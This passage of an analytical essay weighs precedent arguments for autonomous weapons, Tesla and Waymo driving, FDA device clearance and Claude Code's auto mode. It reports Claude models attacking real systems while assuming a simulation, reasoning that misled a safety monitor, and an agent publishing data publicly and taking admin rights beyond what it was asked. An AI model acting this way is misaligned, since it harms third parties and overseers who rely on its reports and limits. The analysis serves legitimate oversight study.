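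- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised, as quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, which was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Neither ruling settled whether a language model can safely run a weapon.

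### Who cited existing weapons

Participants in the dispute cited existing weapons to support different conclusions. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, making clear that he did not object to all autonomy. Horowitz cited Phalanx and radar-seeking missiles to ask for more precise language. ARI cited Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and the Harpy in support of a new law. None of the three argued that the success of these weapons justifies letting language models run weapons too, so it would be unfair to accuse any of them of precedent creep.

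The phrase "all lawful purposes" could nevertheless extend old permissions to new systems. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the military's use of AI models or on their reliability. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", wording that dates from 2012, when no language model could have run a weapon. If a contract allows anything lawful, rules written with older weapons in mind largely determine what the new models may do. Manson told Bateman that the negotiations depended partly on the word "appropriate".

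The Pentagon's directive requires testing and, for many weapons, senior review, whatever software a weapon uses. These requirements are a real safeguard, but they depend on testers knowing how to examine a language model.

### Horowitz's position

Horowitz agreed with Anthropic about the technology but criticised its wording. He told Schneider that militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and that talk of "fully autonomous weapons" does everyone a disservice "because nobody knows what they mean". Amodei had in fact defined them as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. But that definition also covers the original Harpy, which has nothing in common with a language model, so the phrase does obscure the issue Anthropic wanted to raise.

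Horowitz thought that language models were not ready for autonomous weapons and would struggle to pass the Pentagon's review. He said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic for such a weapon. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported no publicly known use of a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

Manson's reporting suggests that the question was at least partly practical. In 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, with language models translating the spoken orders. Anthropic entered but was not selected. Translating "move left" is very different from choosing a target, but a mistranslated order could still send armed drones to the wrong place.

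Horowitz also saw some merit in separating models that run in the cloud from models that run on the weapon. An autonomous weapon usually has to work without a data link, so a model available only through the cloud could not control it after launch. He stressed that this depends on current technology, and smaller models might one day fit on a weapon. A cloud model could still help people choose a target before launch, and so contribute to a decision to kill.

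Horowitz emphasised that the law holds people responsible for the force they use, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. Commanders must judge whether an attack distinguishes fighters from civilians and whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. Horowitz would not find the ethical objections very persuasive if a commander remained responsible and the weapon hit its target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old soldier.

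This is a good answer to the fear that nobody would be accountable. But a commander can make those judgements only if they can roughly predict what the weapon will do, which is possible with Phalanx but much harder with a language model. The law might therefore identify someone to blame without preventing the harm. Schneider raised a different objection, that legal rules offer little protection if leaders ignore them. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons.

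### Language models in command decisions

Horowitz worried more about senior leaders who trust AI recommendations too much. This concern is closer to how the military already uses language models. Maven has grown into Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of data and helps staff match weapons to targets. According to Manson, American forces used it with Claude in the 2026 war against Iran. Claude sped up the work that leads to a decision, but it did not find targets in images. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though Manson cautions that AI may not be the reason.

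A person still makes the final decision to strike. But when Manson studied the system in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in a decision cycle where people had been involved. Computers had taken over three of these, and a person only supervised a fourth. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been right every time, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also approved a machine's classification, and their approval meant little because they had almost nothing to check it against.

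Some evidence on command decisions comes from simulations. Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding. How'd we get here?* mentions a study in which AI models in simulated nuclear crises chose the nuclear option 95 per cent of the time. That is alarming, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what other options the models had and how often people would have chosen the nuclear one. Manson also cites research that chatbots tend to agree with their users and can favour escalation. An official told her that instructions to check for escalation could control the problem rather well, and she thought the military should keep testing this.

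### Why old failures might not recur

Patriot classified the Tornado mainly by its path and its failure to answer an electronic signal. A more general system could also have used the published route back to base, the times when coalition aircraft were due to return, and Iraq's known weapons. On the Vincennes, a crew member failed to find Flight 655 on a list of airline flights. A language model could probably have checked the list in seconds and told the crew that a scheduled airliner was overdue. Neither system would have needed the authority to fire for these tasks.

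Trained systems have already helped in ambiguous situations. Manson describes a planned American strike in which the software quickly detected a farmer walking across a field. People took about 40 seconds to notice the farmer and called off the strike in time. In other cases, the software located American marines in a battle fast enough for commanders to confirm the marines were safe before firing at the enemy.

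These are good reasons not to assume that new systems will repeat Patriot's mistakes. But they are selected successes, mostly from people who worked on the project, and in each case people decided what to do with the information. A Maven team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 went much further, telling Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that a machine cannot be worse than a human. Most of Maven's early detections were wrong, which shows that a machine can be worse. A fairer test of the claim about the 2011 attack would be to run the software on that incident and on many cases in which firing was correct.

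### Why old successes reveal less

The flexibility that might have helped the Vincennes also gives a language model more ways to fail. Phalanx can fire at the wrong target or miss a real threat by not firing. A language model connected to other software could misread a report, invent a fact, send an order to the wrong unit or take an action that nobody had considered. In the failure-rate formula, its work covers far more situations, and the older weapons have no record in most of them.

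In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They attacked real systems while trying to complete their exercises.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic's researchers reran the episode from various points with stronger evidence that it was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. A different model correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

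The investigation also shows how hard it is to trace a language model's failures. In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning referred to a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and it regretted inferring so much from what the models wrote. It found no single root cause. The models' written reasoning misled an automated monitor in much the same way. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning.

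These incidents are not evidence that Claude would misuse a weapon. The models were doing offensive exercises without their usual safeguards, they pursued only their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. Such incidents also seem rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. But dividing four by 481 million would understate the risk, because few of those transcripts came from tests in which a model was told to attack something and had a live connection by mistake.

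The incidents do undermine the assumption that a model will behave in real use as its developers expect from tests. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this serious. Phalanx does not have this problem, because it responds the same way to a practice target and an enemy missile if both produce the same radar track. A language model's behaviour can depend on whether its surroundings look real. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to treat situations as simulated because so much of their training takes place in simulations. A military model trained mostly in war games might have the same tendency, and could treat a real village as part of an exercise.

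When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the improvement means outside a simulation. An army testing a language model for a weapon would face the same difficulty. It could reduce the problem by running the model on real equipment in the field, with the weapon disarmed and nothing in the instructions to indicate a trial, but the model might still detect signs that the testers had missed.

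## The same argument for cars, medical devices and software agents

Armies seldom publish data on how their automated weapons perform. There is more data on civilian machines, because American law requires companies to report crashes of driverless cars and serious injuries from medical devices, and software companies can count the commands their customers approve. This data makes it easier to check whether an argument from existing automation was sound.

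### Lifts and aircraft autopilots

At a technology conference in 2015, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that driverless cars would become as normal as lifts. He said lifts had human operators until engineers developed "some simple circuitry" to take passengers to the floor they chose. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Describes the Future of Self-Driving Cars* has the transcript.

The comparison is reasonable as a prediction about habits, since hardly anyone now worries about riding in a lift without an operator. It is weak evidence about safety because a lift moves along one line in a closed shaft, with doors that keep everyone else out. Musk described the difference himself a few minutes later, saying that a car travelling between about 10 and 50 miles an hour in a complicated suburb may meet road closures, open manholes, bicycles and children at play, while on a motorway "the set of possibilities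 is much reduced".

Musk expected regulators to demand a large amount of statistical proof for driverless cars, and he did not ask them to approve the cars because lifts had worked. He suggested collecting the proof in "shadow mode", in which the computer records what it would have done while a person drives. He was too optimistic about the timing, since he almost regarded the problem as solved, but his method would have produced evidence about cars.

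Tesla relied more heavily on a comparison with aircraft. In 2016 the German transport authority asked the company to stop calling its driver-assistance system "Autopilot", because the name might mislead people into thinking the car could drive itself. Tesla replied that it was using the word as the aerospace industry had for decades, for "a support system that operates under the direct supervision of a human pilot". Electrek's *Tesla is being pressured by Germany and California DMV* (2016) found some merit in this reply, because pilots must also "maintain vigilance over the system" under American aviation rules. Musk later repeated that the name came from aviation, according to InsideHook's *The Controversy Over Tesla Autopilot, Explained*.

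Tesla was right about the definition. But aviation is a precedent for supervised automation, and its good record depends partly on who supervises. Airline pilots train for the job, and at cruising altitude they are usually miles from anything they could hit. A driver may have no training with the system and only a second or two to react. Decades of safe flights with autopilots are therefore weak evidence of how well ordinary drivers will supervise a car.

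The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by car insurers, asked 2,005 drivers in late 2018 what they thought was safe to do while using various systems, which it identified by name. *Study* (Sumagaysay, 2019) reports that drivers were most likely to consider each behaviour in the survey safe when the system was called "Autopilot". *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (Claims Journal, 2019) reports that almost half thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, although Tesla's manual called the steering a hands-on feature. The survey measured reactions to a name, so it does not show how Tesla owners behave once they have used the system.

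### What regulators and courts decided about the name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021. Tesla said in its defence that it had relied on the department's "implicit approval", because the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 and had done nothing (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations*, 2023).

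A company that built a brand while the regulator looked on can reasonably object that sudden punishment is unfair. But the regulator's silence doesn't affect whether the names misled buyers, and a regulator can address that objection by giving the company time to change.

In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that both Tesla names were misleading and broke state law, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It objected particularly to an advertisement for a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla avoided any suspension by dropping the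 word from its Californian marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

When regulators objected to the name, Tesla described a system that a person supervises at all times, which is consistent with the comparison to aircraft. Its advertisement went beyond that comparison by describing trips on which the person would have nothing to do.

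Tesla then sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV had never proved that buyers were confused. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is openly scornful of the lawsuit, but Tesla had little reason to exaggerate a figure that hurts its case.

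In Germany, by contrast, the courts ultimately sided with Tesla. In July 2020 a Munich court banned the company from advertising its cars with phrases such as "autopilot inclusive", according to DW's *German court bans Tesla self-driving car adverts* (2020). A higher court ruled for Tesla in October 2021, and the Federal Court of Justice later rejected a complaint about that ruling, as Silicon UK's *Tesla Allowed To Continue Autonomous Driving Advertising In Germany* reported. The German and Californian decisions applied different laws to different advertisements, but both concerned what buyers would understand, so neither settles how safe the cars are.

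In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded about $243 million, most of it as punishment. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to overturn or reduce the award, partly because they think such large penalties discourage useful inventions. The comparison with aviation assumes that someone is supervising the machine, but McGee had stopped, as people who watch over reliable machines tend to do, including Patriot's crews.

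Tesla has also had some success in court. In October 2026 an American appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue the company as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

### Waymo's own record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has less need to cite lifts or aircraft as precedents because it can cite its own cars' record. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figures imply about three such crashes instead of about 58. Crashes that caused any injury and crashes that set off an airbag were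 each 82 per cent less common.

The human drivers in this comparison are everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same counties. Waymo adjusts their crash rate to reflect the neighbourhoods where its taxis spend the most time. Local rates matter because human drivers have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city.

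The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces some of today's driving, but it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive taxi driver. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate on the same basis.

Waymo calculates these numbers itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. It raises the human rate for minor injuries because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment cannot explain the results for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which are just as favourable without any adjustment. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026)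 reports that some safety advocates still consider the data incomplete.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. The table compares the injury crashes it had with the number expected from human drivers.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
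| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo has nearly eliminated injury crashes at intersections but has only about halved rear-end injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so some are crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo, which software has limited ability to prevent. Waymo's overall advantage would probably be smaller in a place where rear-end crashes made up more of the total, even if its cars drove just as well.

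### New cities, snow and motorways

Atlanta gives some idea of how well Waymo's safety record in some cities predicts its record in another. Waymo's blog update of June 2026 was the first to analyse the city. By the end of that month its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there and had about seven injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 56. This 87 per cent reduction is close to the figure for all five areas, so a prediction based on the earlier cities would have been right.

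There is much less evidence on serious injuries in Atlanta. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none. The case that Waymo prevents serious injuries in Atlanta therefore still rests mostly on its results in other cities. Relying on that precedent is sensible as long as Atlanta's streets and weather are similar to theirs.

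The same reasoning does not extend to Minneapolis in January, because none of the five areas gets much snow and Waymo's miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it. The published comparison also leaves out motorways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. The benchmark cannot account for the time of day, either. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so if Waymo's taxis do more of their driving then than human drivers do, the comparison may understate how safe the taxis are.

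Waymo includes deaths in its figures for serious injuries but does not yet publish a separate comparison for them, because it has too few miles to detect a difference. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed a fleet with no deaths and used a national death rate that includes motorways.

The record is further limited because it combines many versions of the software, and the newest has driven only some of the miles. The cars can also ask a remote human assistant for help in unusual situations, so the record reflects the cars and their assistants together. A company that copied the software but not the assistants could not expect the same results.

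Before each software release, Waymo prepares a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses its crash record to check whether this process works, not as permission to release new software. This approach handles new conditions well, provided the tests include those conditions, such as snow for a snowy city.

Other people have started to use Waymo as a precedent. Schneider suggested to Horowitz that autonomous drones might be to exhausted soldiers what Waymo is to human drivers. The comparison assumes that the drones would hit their targets more accurately than the soldiers, which Waymo's results cannot show. Drones in a war would face an enemy studying how to make them hit the wrong target, and Waymo's cars in Phoenix face nothing similar. There is also no human benchmark for the drones, because no army publishes how often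 its soldiers attack the wrong target. Waymo does set a good precedent by publishing every injury alongside the distance driven.

### Substantial equivalence in medicine

American medical regulation has made the argument from precedent an official procedure. A company that wants to sell a moderate-risk device usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. This route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, spares the company from having to show from scratch that the device is safe and effective.

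The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ, but the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the company must provide evidence that the device performs at least as well. That evidence often comes from laboratory tests, without a trial in patients.

The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and that one by comparison with another. Congress created the route in 1976, so a chain of comparisons can end with a product sold before the law required any such review.

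*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one of these chains through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain leads to the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The oldest devices included metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned because too many failed. The ASR XL went on sale without a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

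Such a chain of comparisons can be unreasonable even when each comparison is reasonable. One hip may have a slightly larger ball than its predicate, the next a shallower cup, and the next a different method of fixing the cup to the bone. If each of 20 successive comparisons has a 3 per cent chance of missing an important difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. These figures are invented, and real errors might cancel out or be discovered along the way, but the example shows why approving each step carefully is not the same as testing the final device.

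In 2016 the FDA ended this chain by making manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips use its stricter route, premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that a device is safe and effective.

### AI devices and their predecessors

Most of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised came through 510(k). Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, traced the chain of predicates behind the AI devices the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021, recorded what task the software performed at each step, and looked for recalls.

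More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate with no AI in it. In radiology, the task also changed often along the chain of predicates. For example, a program that outlines an organ on a scan could become the ancestor of one that flags a suspected disease. Both analyse images, but a radiologist can usually see a poor outline and may not notice a missed disease.

The study is good evidence that the comparisons are often loose, but it doesn't show that the devices are dangerous. The FDA can ask for tests of the new software regardless of the predicate, and Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

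*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found more recalls than earlier work had. It examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, had a total of 182 recalls, and 43 per cent of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. A quick recall may mean that a device was tested too little beforehand, but it can also mean that somebody was monitoring it closely. A device with no recalls may simply not have been checked.

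A predicate's record carries some information. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied the most serious class of recall across medical devices in general and found that devices whose predicates had such a recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves. This suggests that related devices share causes of failure, which counts against dismissing the 510(k) route outright. It also suggests an easy improvement, which is to bar companies from citing predicates with serious recalls unless they show they have removed the fault.

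### The case for the 510(k) route

Defenders of the 510(k) route point out that most new devices are small variations on old ones. If every slightly longer catheter needed a clinical trial, patients would wait years for minor improvements, and the trials would put some of them at risk to answer questions that engineers can settle with bench tests. Ralph Hall, a law professor who studied recalls from 2005 to 2009, found that fewer than one 510(k) submission in 200 had led to a recall of the most serious class. That rate is reassuring for the route as a whole, but an average over thousands of simple products is weak evidence of the safety of a complicated implant or a program that reads scans.

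The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, was harsher in 2011. It concluded that the route could not serve as a general test of safety and effectiveness, because it only compares a device with an older one that may never have been shown to be safe. The institute did not claim that the devices on the market were unsafe. It recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it.

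A novel device with no suitable predicate can instead take the De Novo path. The company must show directly that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the FDA sets conditions for devices of that type. IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, took this path in 2018. It was the first system the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a specialist interpreting the image. Its makers supported this new autonomy by testing the system on 900 patients at ordinary clinics, not by arguing that software had helped doctors look at eyes for years.

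Once the FDA has accepted a De Novo device, other companies can use it as a predicate. Such a device is a better start to a chain of predicates than a hip implant from the 1960s, because direct evidence supports it. But the tenth device in a chain that began with IDx-DR could still be very different from the original.

### Permission prompts

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other programs. One example is Claude Code, the programming assistant that Schneider allowed to work without asking permission. It edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and originally asked for approval before each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

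Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined millions of interactions to find out how much freedom people give agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, about 9 per cent of the time compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's summary.

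The two trends fit together if experienced users have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop"). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives the same interpretation. Factors other than trust could also explain the figures, since people who dislike the tool probably give up before their 750th session, and some users may have taken a while to find the setting.

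The typical turn, the stretch of work between a user's messages, still lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was steady even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were changing as well as the software. Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That may be true of finishing long tasks, but it does not follow that the models would avoid damage just as reliably, and an agent needs to do both.

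### How one approval grows into another

A programmer who has watched an agent run the same tests 300 times without trouble can reasonably stop approving each run. By the rule of three, the failure rate for that task is probably below 1 per cent, and a failed test run wastes a few minutes. The 300 runs provide no evidence about how often the agent would delete the wrong database, because it has had no opportunity to do so. Even if the two failure rates were equal, a 1 per cent chance of losing the database would be unacceptable.

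Computer settings make it easy to confuse these permissions. A programmer who is tired of approving one Python script can create a rule that allows any Python command, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of command-line users had written their own rules by June 2026, many of them this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Most of these users probably never argued that the agent had earned so much freedom, and chose a broad rule because it was the quickest way to stop the approval requests.

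In August 2026 Anthropic's software agent stopped asking most subscribers for permission by default. In the new "auto mode", a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode ignores very broad permission rules that users have written. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

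Anthropic justified the change by comparing the checker with people. Users were approving 97 per cent of requests, but that might only mean that most were harmless. So Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode stopped 937 (89 per cent). The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

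The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89 to just under 90 per cent. Those who argued that Aegis would have done better than the crew of the Vincennes had no such comparison.

The testers may have been more careless than people working on their own projects. Anthropic's figures from real use point the same way but are less conclusive. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

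This evidence shows that a tired person clicking "approve" is a poor check and that this particular checker is a better one, but not that agents can do without checks. Anthropic still advises people to review changes to important live systems themselves. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too. Its published figures come only from Claude Code, and apps that send messages or handle documents may fail in different ways. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but readers would need test results from the other apps to judge how far the 89 per cent figure applies to them.

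### Are agents just more automation?

Computers have run unsupervised for decades. A company's server may copy its files every night and delete the old copies without anyone's approval, so it can seem odd to require approval when an agent does the same thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect a shift like the one in the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over manual work and people increasingly operated and supervised the machines.

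"AI as Normal Technology" is right that AI has much in common with earlier automation. It says that controlling AI systems will probably become a growing part of human work, and it recommends established precautions such as giving a system access only to what it needs. Someone who cited the same history to argue that agents need no supervision would be leaving out the controls that were used with earlier automation.

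The nightly script is a good precedent for an agent that can only do what the script does. A script that cannot reach the drive where it stores a report normally stops with an error message. But when an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another time, when someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing information, it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions.

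An agent is useful largely because it looks for another way when the first one fails, so decades of reliable scripts are weak evidence of what it will do next. A company can restore much of the scripts' record as evidence by restricting the agent's choices, for example by giving it an account that cannot publish anything outside the company, so that its inventiveness matters less.

### How soon a mistake would show

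The arguments for Waymo, the hip implant and the programmer with 300 clean test runs all relied on past experience, but people would not have discovered an error equally fast in each case. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At its usual rate, it would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance. If a new version of the software doubled the rate, there would be about 68, and the company and the regulator would both see the increase within months. Waymo's cars add to this direct record as long as they keep driving, which continues to test it, but only on the roads where they drive.

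The ASR XL was on sale in the United States for about five years before DePuy recalled it. The FDA had compared the design with its predecessors, but a chain of comparisons doesn't measure what happens to patients. Doctors had to notice the failures afterwards, case by case, and a national registry had to add them up. Regulators can use the chain to decide which tests a new device can skip, but they need something like the registry to find out when that decision was wrong.

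The programmer may find a deleted file within minutes but never learn that the agent has exposed a password. One person also sees too few commands to notice a fault that appears once in 100,000. Anthropic can detect such faults by combining many users' sessions, which produces a record closer to Waymo's than one person's experience is. Those combined figures are more useful than 300 clean test runs to a programmer considering whether to give an agent access to a live customer database. For that kind of work, Anthropic advises checking the agent's actions personally.
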